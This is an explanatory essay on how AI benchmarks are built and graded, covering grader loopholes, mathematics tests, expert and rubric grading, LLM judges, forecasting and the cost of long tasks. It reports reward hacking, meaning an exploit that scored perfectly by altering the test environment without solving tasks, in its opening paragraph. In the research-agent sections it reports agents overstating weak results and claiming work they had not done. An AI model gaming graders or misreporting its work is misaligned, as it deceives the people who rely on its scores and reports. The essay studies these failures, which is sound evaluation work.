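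A grader's mistakes are more serious when the grader is also used for training. A loophole in a benchmark raises the score of any agent that happens to find it, but in training the agent is also rewarded for using the loophole and becomes more likely to use it again, which researchers call reward hacking. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any task. The graders ran their tests in an environment that the agent could alter, and based their scores on the output.

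### Mathematics: from answer keys to open problems

Mathematics benchmarks have gone through the loop several times. The early ones used problems with short answers. Every answer in the AIME contest, for example, is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can grade it by comparing two numbers. The program doesn't check the reasoning, so a model can get credit for a correct answer it reached by a faulty argument.

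When models mastered contest problems, researchers turned to harder ones with the same kind of answer. FrontierMath's problems are difficult for specialists, but each has a definite answer that a program can check. Even its hardest tier is now saturated. Because someone must know the answers before the test begins, tests like this can show at most that a model matches the people who wrote the answer key.

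Some problems can be checked without an answer key. The blog post *rethinking verifiability* distinguishes these from tasks, such as competition mathematics, that require privileged information to check. One of Wei's examples, finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1, belongs to the first group. A program can check a proposed arrangement without knowing the best one, by confirming that the 11 hexagons fit without overlapping and then measuring the outer hexagon. A new record is therefore as easy to check as an old one. Google's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to propose and improve programs, works on problems of this kind.

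With Lean, computers can also check proofs automatically. A mathematician writes the theorem in Lean's formal language, and a small program checks that each step of the proof follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms or proven results. It rejects the proof if any step fails, however long or unfamiliar the argument is. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, because a slightly wrong definition can turn a famous problem into an easy one. But the statement is usually much shorter than the proof, and people can write it without having solved the problem.

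The difficulty of a benchmark made up of open problems is therefore not limited to that of problems people have already solved. Epoch AI has one, called FrontierMath: Open Problems. But nobody knows how hard each open problem is, or whether it has a solution. If no model solves any of them, the scores don't separate the models. Once a solution is public, later models can learn it, so the problem is no longer a fresh test.

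Models began to solve such problems in 2026. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, accepted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) that AI can now solve major outstanding problems in many fields. Terence Tao published their declaration on his blog on 11 September, a week after AI had solved one of the biggest of these problems (Howlett, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, Scientific American).

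The medallists object to companies using these problems as a benchmark. They argue that solving a famous problem used to be a certain sign of new insight. Other mathematicians then studied the solution, simplified it and connected it to earlier work, until a student could learn it from a textbook. Solving the problem was only a "tool and proxy" for this understanding. AI companies often rush to announce solutions without a write-up that isolates the new ideas and cites earlier research. The medallists fear that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could damage the field and leave nobody to develop the ideas behind them.

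This is an objection about construct validity. Lean can establish that a theorem is true, but it doesn't measure whether the proof helps anyone understand the subject. When people wrote all the proofs, a new proof usually brought understanding too, because the person who found it had to understand it. That connection is weaker when a model finds the proof, so proving a theorem is now poorer evidence of progress in mathematics, though it is still excellent evidence that the model can prove theorems.

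Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He accepted that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argued that what counts as understanding changes. Mathematicians already rely on computer-assisted proofs, and the classification of finite simple groups (basic building blocks of symmetry) runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. He expects it may take many mathematicians to interpret an AI's proof, and he doesn't think that is necessarily a fault.

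Nguyen works for one of the companies whose practices the medallists criticise, but his examples are fair, and they show that mathematicians can accept a proof before any individual understands all of it. They don't resolve the worry about pace, because mathematicians spent decades on the finite simple groups and may not have decades for each of hundreds of new proofs. Neither side offers a way to score understanding, and understanding lacks most of the properties on Wei's list.

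### Where benchmarks exist and how long they last

Easy automatic checking explains fairly well which tasks have benchmarks. Tests of AI research are a useful case because they share a subject but differ in how they are graded. Kirgis and colleagues list 12 selected evaluations and experiments that a program or language model can score, and three that relied on human reviewers. The people who build these tests know AI research well, so unfamiliarity with the work can't explain the imbalance.

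Benchmarks of professional work also tend to use automatic checking. Agents' Last Exam sets long tasks from various professions, but scripts compare most of the results with experts' reference solutions. A language model acts as judge in under 7% of the benchmark's workflows, according to *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026). Wang and colleagues write that management and legal work are hard to test because goals are ambiguous and results take a long time to verify.

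But easy automatic checking isn't enough to ensure that a field gets many benchmarks. Architecture and engineering was also among the neglected fields in their count, although software can simulate many designs. Dong and colleagues give the example of a bracket that must carry a load and should be as light as possible. One physics check and one measurement of mass could grade any design. The benchmark builders' backgrounds and the demand for coding tools probably matter as well.

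The explanation is weaker for how long benchmarks last. Akhtar and colleagues found that answer format made no difference to saturation, but they counted a benchmark as "open-ended" if the model writes its own answer instead of choosing from a list. Such questions can still have a single correct answer, as many mathematics problems do. The study didn't record how hard the answers were to check, so it doesn't show whether easily checked benchmarks saturate sooner, as verifier's law would suggest.

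How long a benchmark stays useful also depends on its difficulty. Automatic tests grade every task in Terminal-Bench-Science, yet even the best models still score well below the maximum. To isolate the effect of grading cost, researchers would need to compare pairs of benchmarks that were equally hard when released but cost different amounts to grade.

### Is there a growing gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks?

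If verifier's law is right, models should improve faster on verifiable tasks than on others. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) believe this is happening. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they describe a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Their main evidence is the study by Kirgis and colleagues, which all three co-authored.

For that study, the researchers gave the central questions of two unpublished AI papers to agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments and full access to the web, but couldn't look up the findings because the papers weren't public. The people who wrote those papers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

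The agents did all the engineering without human help, but their papers received overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours and spent less than half the model budget. They tested ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as substantial findings. Nearly all of these failures recurred when one project was repeated with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in different software.

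The agents had other AI systems review their drafts dozens of times, and none of the reviews recommended acceptance. The reviews raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research, so a lack of feedback during the work wasn't the main problem. The result fits the idea that models have had little training in open-ended research, but it also fits the simpler explanation that such research is harder than engineering.

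Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question. The scores are low enough that bias probably doesn't explain the rejections. But the study measured open-ended research at only one point in time, with models that are no longer the newest, so its evidence for a gap doesn't show that the gap is growing. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the evaluations regularly, which could show whether it is.

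*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) also found low performance in an October 2026 test. Nine leading agents each wrote 15 follow-up papers on research directions supplied by scientists at US national laboratories. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions the scientists had set for an acceptable paper, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agent hadn't done or reported numbers that contradicted its records. Requiring papers to meet every condition is strict, and because every agent scored zero, the result doesn't show which came closest.

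Another experiment suggests that the line between verifiable and open-ended tasks may be drawn in the wrong place. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to discover a new training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. They scored the agents by how much a trained model's performance improved, so nobody had to judge the quality of a paper. The agents still achieved at most 15% of the human technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

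The task has a clear measure of success, but testing each idea takes a training run, so the task lacks the speed and scale on Wei's list. This is only one technique, and the agents may have failed because it was hard to invent rather than because feedback was slow. Still, a task with an objective score can take a lot of time and compute to check, and verifier's law doesn't predict rapid progress on such a task.

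## How work without a single right answer is graded

A strategy memo or a film script has no answer key, because many versions could be good. Benchmark makers instead rely mainly on experts' comparisons of two pieces of work, scores against a rubric, a language model's judgment, or real outcomes, such as a client's decision or the event a model tried to predict.

### Experts comparing two pieces of work

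The best-known benchmark that relies on expert comparison is GDPval, which OpenAI published in 2025. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, 30 for each of 44 occupations, based on their own work. Patwardhan and colleagues made 220 of the tasks public. Each one consists of a request, often with reference files such as spreadsheets or drawings, and a professional's finished work. Professionals took an average of about 6.7 hours to complete a public task.

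Another professional from the same occupation reads the request and the files, then judges whether the model's work or the human's is better without being told which is which. The model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties. In the original study, each model attempted every public task three times and three graders judged each attempt, for a total of nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model.

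Two graders agreed 71% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance if there are no ties. When other experts re-rated tasks that GPT-5 had lost to the human, about 23% of their ratings placed the model's work above the human's. The most common rating was that the model's work was acceptable but weaker. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic".

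The grading is expensive. Experts new to a task took 109 minutes on average to judge an attempt, about 27% as long as doing the work, which costs $86 at median wages. If every comparison took that long, grading one model would take about 3,600 hours and cost $170,000. Graders are faster on tasks they already know, which would lower the cost, but professionals this experienced also earn more than the median, which would raise it.

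Review also reduces how much time a model saves at work. GPT-5 finished the tasks 90 times as fast as the experts did. But Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that when an expert reviews each attempt and redoes the ones that fall short, the whole process is only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI.

Comparisons like these can reward the wrong things. The graders may have recognised some models by their style, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. A prompt telling GPT-5 to check its layouts and formatting raised its win rate by 5 percentage points, even though it added nothing to the model's professional knowledge. Clients reasonably care about formatting, but a single win rate doesn't show how much of a model's lead comes from formatting and how much from analysis.

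GDPval's requests are also unusually complete. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened some of them to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. GDPval also excludes work that depends on communication between people, so it doesn't ease the shortage of tests of social skill.

GDPval scores have risen quickly. The best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. By April 2026 the figure was 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. OpenAI's September announcement of GPT-6 Astra didn't include a GDPval score (EconoTimes, 2026).

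OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) provides some evidence on whether GDPval scores predict use. It compared GPT-5.6's gains on the benchmark with changes in how often business customers chose OpenAI's strongest models. Departments where the model had improved more tended to increase their use faster, but the correlation across 19 departments was only 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). That correlation accounts for about 12% of the variation, and with 19 data points it could easily be due to chance.

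### How disagreement between graders limits a test

Suppose two experts agree on 70% of pairs, close to the GDPval figure. Model A's work is truly better than the human's on 55% of tasks, and model B's on 50%. The number of comparisons needed to show that A is better depends on some simplifying assumptions:

- One piece of work in every pair is truly better, and graders never declare a tie.
- Every grader picks the better piece with the same probability, q, and graders make their mistakes independently.
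- Each comparison uses a new task and one grader.
- The test should have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level.

Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right with probability q and they agree on 70% of pairs, then q² + (1 − q)² = 0.70. So q is about 0.82, and each grader is wrong on about 18% of pairs.

A model that is truly better on a share w of the tasks will win a share p = wq + (1 − w)(1 − q) of the comparisons. That comes to 53.2% for model A and 50% for model B, so the graders' mistakes have shrunk the gap from 5 percentage points to 3.2. The standard formula for the number of comparisons per model is:

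n = 7.85 × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (p_A − p_B)²

The result is about 3,900 comparisons for each model, or about 1,560 if graders never made mistakes. The table shows the same calculation for other gaps, with model B kept at 50%.

| True gap between the models | Comparisons per model, perfect graders | Comparisons per model, graders who agree on 70% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 385 | 970 |
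| 5 points | 1,560 | 3,900 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 24,500 |

If graders agree on a share *a* of the pairs, disagreement multiplies the number of comparisons needed by about 1/(2*a* − 1), which is 2.5 at 70% agreement and 5 at 60%. At GDPval's $86 per comparison, detecting the 5-point gap would cost about $670,000 for the two models together.

If three graders vote on every pair, the majority is right 91% of the time and the test needs only about 2,300 pairs per model, but the number of individual judgements rises from 3,900 to about 6,900. A benchmark maker with plenty of tasks should therefore spend the money on more pairs. Extra graders make sense when tasks are scarce or cost more to write than to grade. Giving both models the same tasks would also help, because neither could then benefit from getting easier tasks.

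Graders' mistakes also lower the highest score a model is likely to reach. At 71% agreement, under the same assumptions, a model that was truly better than the human on every task would still win only about 82% of its comparisons. GPT-5.5 scored higher than that, at 84.9%, which is possible because the score includes ties and because graders probably agree more often when one piece is clearly better. This rough calculation suggests that a score in the mid-80s has less room to rise than the 15 points remaining to 100%.

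Patwardhan and colleagues argue that win rates have no upper limit, because testers can replace the human work with work from increasingly strong models. The score would then compare a model with another model instead of with a person, and a model that beats last year's model 60% of the time may be no closer to what an employer needs. GPT-5.5's lead of 1.9 points over GPT-5.4 is too small to show which model is better, even if OpenAI again used 1,980 comparisons and all of them were independent.

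### Scoring by rubric

A rubric lets graders judge a response one criterion at a time instead of giving a single overall verdict. In *HealthBench* (2025), Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI had 262 physicians write criteria for 5,000 conversations about health. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for harmful or mistaken content. A model's score on a conversation is the number of points it earns divided by the most it could earn.

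In a tax question from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), Anna moved out of her flat in August 2024 and wanted to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. Homeowners in the United States can usually exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from tax if they lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. An agent correctly told her that both dates would qualify, but didn't warn her that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, which would matter if the sale were delayed.

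Suppose a tax adviser had written the following rubric for her question, and the agent's answer had mentioned the $250,000 limit.

| Criterion | Points | Agent's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Says that a sale in October 2026 would qualify | 5 | 5 |
| Says that a sale in January 2027 would qualify | 5 | 5 |
| Gives the $250,000 limit | 3 | 3 |
| Warns that she stops qualifying around the end of August 2027 | 7 | 0 |
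| States a tax rule that doesn't exist | −8 | 0 |
| **Total** | **20 possible** | **13 (65%)** |

Another grader would probably give the same marks, since each line of the rubric covers one fact. The scores also show what went wrong, which losing a side-by-side comparison doesn't.

But the result depends on whether the adviser thought of the deadline when writing the rubric. Without that line, the agent would have scored 13 out of 13, and so would a better answer that included the warning. A rubric can't give points for a good idea that its author didn't foresee, which is a serious limitation for research or strategy, where an unexpected idea may be the most valuable part of the work. It also gives little credit for choosing what to leave out. An answer that listed the deadline among 30 minor warnings would earn the same 7 points as one that opened with it, unless another line penalised the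 clutter.

Surge AI sells expert-written data to AI developers, so it has an interest in showing that tax work is hard to test. Its example is still fair, because clients often don't know which question to ask.

Writing the criteria takes much of the labour. In *PaperBench* (2025), Starace, Jaffe and colleagues tested whether agents could replicate 20 AI research papers from scratch. With help from the people who wrote those papers, they divided the work into 8,316 separately gradable outcomes. An expert needed tens of hours to grade one attempt by hand, while a language model could do it for about $66. Language models therefore often do the grading when a benchmark uses a rubric. A model also graded HealthBench, and Arora and colleagues found that it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

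The rule for combining criteria can matter as much as the criteria themselves. On GDP.pdf, the long-document test, Artificial Analysis fails any answer that misses a single criterion. If each item had ten criteria and a model met each one 90% of the time, independently, it would pass only 35% of the items. The best score in late October, 33%, could therefore come from answers that were mostly right. The strict rule suits work that a single mistake would ruin, such as a dosage calculation, but it gives a much lower score than averaging over the criteria would.

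### Language models as judges

An LLM judge can also compare two complete pieces of work. Patwardhan and colleagues trained one for GDPval that receives the request, the reference files, a rubric and both pieces of work, and picks the better piece. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other. Under the assumptions of the worked example, that means the judge picks the better piece about 75% of the time and a human expert about 82%. The judge would need about 1.7 times as many comparisons as a human expert to tell which of two models is better, but it would still be much cheaper overall if each comparison costs a few cents or dollars instead of $86.

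This holds only if the judge's mistakes are random, so that they average out over many comparisons. If the judge is biased towards one model's style, a larger sample would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. OpenAI still recommends human experts for grading GDPval and doesn't provide automatic grades for every public task.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues measured three such biases in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023):

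- **Position:** They showed GPT-4 two similar answers and then swapped their order. It gave the same verdict both times in only 65% of cases.
- **Length:** They padded answers with reworded copies of points already in them. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude preferred the padded answer about 91% of the time, and GPT-4 about 9%.
- **Own style:** Compared with human judges, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 points higher, and the early Claude about 25 points higher. The researchers considered the data too limited to settle whether this was favouritism.

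Position bias is the easiest of these to correct, because a tester can run every comparison in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie. Length bias is harder to correct because longer answers are sometimes better. A judge's preference for its own style may distort rankings the most, since the judge is often closely related to one of the models being tested. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) reports that models can often tell their own text from other text, and that models that are better at this favour their own text more.

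These experiments used older models, so the percentages are weak evidence about current judges. GPT-4 was far less susceptible to padding than the weaker models, which suggests that some biases shrink as models improve. Agreement with human experts also depends heavily on the task. On everyday chat questions, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with experts on 85% of the pairs that had a clear winner, slightly more than the experts agreed with each other. On GDPval's professional work, a newer judge's agreement rate was 66%.

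A judge may also have to grade work that is better than it could produce. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions that included business and finance. Judges agreed well with human experts on questions the judges could answer correctly, but much less on questions they couldn't. Giving judges a correct reference answer written by a person helped a great deal, and a weaker judge with a good reference could even outperform a stronger judge without one. But this remedy is hardest to apply to open-ended work, where testers need it most, because such work has no single reference answer.

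By contrast, AI reviewers in the research experiment by Kirgis and colleagues anticipated many of the human graders' objections, which suggests that models can recognise some faults they can't repair. But those reviewers never recommended acceptance, and both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. A better test would include papers that experts consider excellent, to see whether the AI reviewers could identify them. For now, LLM judges seem dependable for finding missing parts and known kinds of error, but much less dependable for ranking two strong pieces of work.

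### Would a client accept the work?

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to a market test. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed, including animations, architectural drawings and video games. The median project took a person about 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the client's brief and files and must produce the whole deliverable.

Trained evaluators, rather than paying clients, compare the agent's version with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's as commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. When the benchmark appeared in October 2025, the best agent's rate was 2.5%, or six projects out of 240.

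Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of the projects at random would agree about 95% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. Many of the rejections were probably obvious, since the agents often handed in incomplete or corrupted files. But the 94.4% figure doesn't show how well evaluators would agree on borderline work, which will become more common as agents improve.

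Evaluating a whole project also takes much longer than marking a short answer. And a client's acceptance is an imperfect measure of quality. A client might accept a weak logo because the deadline was close, or reject a good one because it wasn't what they had imagined. Judging work by whether a hypothetical "reasonable client" would accept it removes some of this noise, but loses the evidence that real buyers would provide.

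### Forecasts that time resolves

The answer to a forecasting question is unknown when the model responds, but graders can later check the forecast against what happened. For example, the model might estimate the probability that a government will pass a law by a given date. Nobody can leak the answer in advance, and graders rarely have to rely on their own taste.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs regular tournaments that compare AI bots with professional forecasters. It scores forecasters using the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. If a professional gives an event an 80% chance, a bot gives it 60%, and the event occurs, the professional leads the bot by 100 × ln(0.8/0.6), or about 29 points, on that question.

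*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. The lead had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. In relative terms, the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did when they led by 20 points, and about 0.3% more when they led by 0.26.

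Neither the summer gap (p = 0.935) nor the change since spring is statistically distinguishable from zero. This result is for a team of the best bots, but a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points. When Wilson ranked individuals, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the previous season. The bots therefore seem to have caught up more as a team than as individuals, perhaps because combining forecasts cancels out more of their mistakes.

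The top entrants in forecasting tournaments are also hard to rank. In the spring tournament, the top ten bots scored between 13.2 and 18.9, but the average confidence interval was about 8.5 points wide, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*, so the scores couldn't establish which bot was best. More questions would help, but those that test long-range judgement can take years to resolve, and by then developers have replaced the models.

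Results on ForecastBench, another forecasting test, depend heavily on the human baseline. In July 2026 its makers announced that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the human forecasts date from 2024 and are compared with AI forecasts on later questions using a statistical adjustment. This adjustment becomes less reliable with time.

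Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, while the AI systems have had two more years to improve. Good Judgment has a commercial reason to defend superforecasters because it sells their predictions, but the objection is sound. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Metaculus avoids this problem because its professionals and bots forecast in the same season.

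The information that forecasters receive can also distort the score. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and the forecasters see the market price, which is itself a good forecast. *The copier line* compares 527 entries with a strategy of repeating that price. Of these, 442 did worse, and none demonstrably did better. A model could therefore score well on these questions by copying the price, so they are weak evidence of how well either models or superforecasters reason about the future. This doesn't refute the claim of parity, since the superforecasters didn't demonstrably beat the price either.

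Unlike an exam, a forecasting test has no known highest achievable score. A perfect score would mean predicting every event with certainty, which is impossible when some events are close to random. If the best bots stop improving, it will be hard to tell whether they have reached the limit of what anyone could predict or only the limit of current methods.

### Is quality a matter of taste, or only expensive to measure?

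Creative work, research judgement and management advice still lack tests that both developers and practitioners widely accept. One partial test is AA-3D, in which people rate interactive 3D scenes that models build. According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra led in November with a rating of 1318, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 1271. If the ratings follow the usual Elo scale, the leader would win about 57% of direct comparisons between the two. The ratings show which scenes people preferred, but not whether any of the scenes were good.

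Developers often measure research activity rather than the value of the research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how much the company's researchers use agents, what they think of them, how many lines of code they change and how many experiments they run. All of these measures could improve even if the research question wasn't worth pursuing.

One explanation for the lack of accepted tests is that quality in these fields is partly a matter of taste, so two editors can prefer different scripts without either being wrong. If so, the worked example's assumption that one piece is always better is false, and hiring more graders would only give a better estimate of what a particular group likes. That estimate can still be useful to a film studio that wants to know its audience, but a different group could legitimately rank the same work differently.

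The opposing view is that quality can be measured, but slowly and expensively. Good research leads to later discoveries, and good advice makes a company more successful. Someone with enough money and patience could observe these results. On this view, expert disagreement is mostly error, and more graders, more tasks or a longer wait would reduce it.

GDPval's figures rule out the extreme version of the first view, at least for office work, because professionals who agree on 71% of pairs must share some standards. Some of their reasons for rejecting the models' work were also hardly matters of taste. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 often promised files but didn't provide them. But the agreement figure alone isn't enough to tell whether the remaining disagreement comes from taste or error.

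An experiment could separate taste from error by having experts judge the same pairs twice, several months apart, without knowing they had seen them before. If they nearly always repeated their own verdicts but often disagreed with one another, the disagreement would mostly reflect stable differences in taste. If they contradicted themselves about as often as they contradicted their colleagues, it would mostly be error. The balance would probably differ between fields, with taste mattering more in judging a film script than a tax return.

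Cost can't be the whole explanation, because some expensive open-ended benchmarks exist. One is *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), a test of professional work on which the best model scored 12% in early November. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that its 206 tasks came from 14 specialised data suppliers. They criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy, and prefer fields where they expect the strongest models to be most valuable. Their 11 fields include law, finance and AI alignment, but not management or creative work. The low scores on GDPx also show that not all open-ended benchmarks saturate as quickly as GDPval seems to be doing.

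There is a fairly strong case that the quality of management advice can be measured. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues gave a randomly chosen group of small-business owners in Kenya an AI mentor based on GPT-4 and compared their results with a control group's. The mentor had no clear effect on average, but owners whose businesses had been doing well improved by about 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse. A panel of experts reading the advice could easily have missed this difference, because the value of the advice depended on who received it and how they used it.

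The trial took 640 business owners and several months to test one AI mentor. Ranking ten models this way would take thousands of owners, and detecting small differences between the best models would take far more.

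## What long, physical and social tasks cost to test

The more an item costs to make and grade, the fewer items a benchmark can have, and some benchmarks are never built because of the cost. An exam can have thousands of questions, but a test in which each item takes a person a week may have only a few dozen, which is often too few to show which of two good models is better.

### What goes into the price of an item

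Somebody has to write the task and its grading criteria, build the environment, pay people to attempt the task for a human baseline, run the model several times and grade the results.

Realistic environments take a lot of work to build. Surge AI's tax benchmark has 50 environments containing 1,789 files, or about 36 each. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), which simulates a software company, took about 3,000 hours of work for 175 tasks, or about 17 hours per task. Human baselines also take time to collect. For *HCAST* (2025), a set of software tasks, Rein, Becker and colleagues collected 563 attempts by skilled people, which took more than 1,500 hours.

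The table compares a benchmark of 1,000 exam questions with one of 100 projects that each take a person 40 hours. All human work costs $100 an hour, three people attempt each item for the baseline, and each model attempts each item six times. An expert needs ten hours to grade a project, a quarter of the time it takes to do, which is about the same fraction as in GDPval. The other figures are round numbers chosen for illustration.

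| Cost | 1,000 exam questions | 100 forty-hour projects |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tasks and grading criteria | 1 hour each: $100,000 | 20 hours each: $200,000 |
| Building environments | None | 20 hours each: $200,000 |
| Human baseline | 5 minutes per attempt: $25,000 | 40 hours per attempt: $1,200,000 |
| Running the model | 5 cents per attempt: $300 | $100 per attempt: $60,000 |
| Grading | By program: almost nothing | 10 hours per attempt: $600,000 |
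| **Total for the first model** | **$125,300** | **$2,260,000** |
| **Each further model** | **$300** | **$660,000** |

A project costs $22,600 and an exam question about $125, so the exam's whole budget would pay for only five projects. The human baseline accounts for more than half of the projects' total cost, which makes it tempting to leave out. Automatic grading would save $600,000 per model, but testing the first model would still cost $1.66 million.

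The price of running agents varies enormously. For the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or less than $2 a run. The agents that tried to write AI research papers in 2026 each had a budget of $3,000 for model use alone. At that price, 600 attempts would cost $1.8 million, making model use the largest item in the table.

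### How fewer items widen the error

If a model passes half of a benchmark's n items and each result is independent, the 95% margin of error on its score is 1.96 × √(0.25/n). This is about 3 percentage points for 1,000 exam questions, 10 points for 100 projects and 14 points for 50. With five projects, only six scores are possible.

Running the model more often on the same tasks doesn't help much. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the nonprofit METR, reports that on tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated runs give new information only about the tasks with mixed results.

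If 100 projects followed this pattern, and each run of a project with mixed results had a 50% chance of success, running each project once would give a margin of error of 9.8 points. Running each one six times would reduce it to 8.3, and even unlimited runs would only reduce it to 8.0. Running 600 different projects once each would reduce it to 4.0, but someone would have to build 500 more projects.

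### How METR turns human working time into a score

METR has probably done more than anyone else to measure the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. Its main measure is the time horizon. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours has an estimated 50% chance of completing a task that takes a human expert two hours, though the model may finish much faster.

To find out how long the tasks take people, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as quickly as possible. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the result is four hours, the square root of 2 × 8.

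These people are new to the task, so their times are closer to a new hire's or freelancer's than to those of someone who knows the project. METR also says its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, because they have clear instructions and a program can check the result.

METR then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. If t is the human time for a task and h is the model's 50% horizon, the standard form of this curve is:

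P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

The number b sets how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%. Suppose h is four hours and b is 1, so that each doubling of a task's length halves the odds of success. The model would then succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon would be one hour. It would succeed on 67% of two-hour tasks, 33% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

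In a long task, later steps depend on earlier ones, as when fixing one fault in a system reveals another. Test designers therefore can't save money by stringing separate short tasks together to make a long one. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people or agents could split the work.

### Too few long tasks

Even after METR expanded its collection in January 2026, only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that just five of those 31 had measured human times, while the other 26 had estimates.

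At $100 an hour, three eight-hour attempts at each of the 26 tasks would cost about $62,000. Some of the tasks take much longer, but wages alone probably don't explain why METR hadn't measured them. METR also needs experts who can spare several days, and a failed attempt doesn't provide a completion time.

The expansion increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which helped lower the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But the estimates also changed. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributes these changes mainly to the new selection of tasks and to random variation between runs.

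The human times are another source of uncertainty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks with few or no successful ones. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because successful times alone underestimate the difficulty of tasks that some experts fail. If all the human times were wrong by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the rate of growth seems more reliable than any particular horizon. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used stronger experts on harder tasks, which could also distort the growth rate.

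*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzes 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human working time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. It finds that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling of the horizon doesn't necessarily mean that models are improving at a steady rate.

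### When models outran METR's tasks

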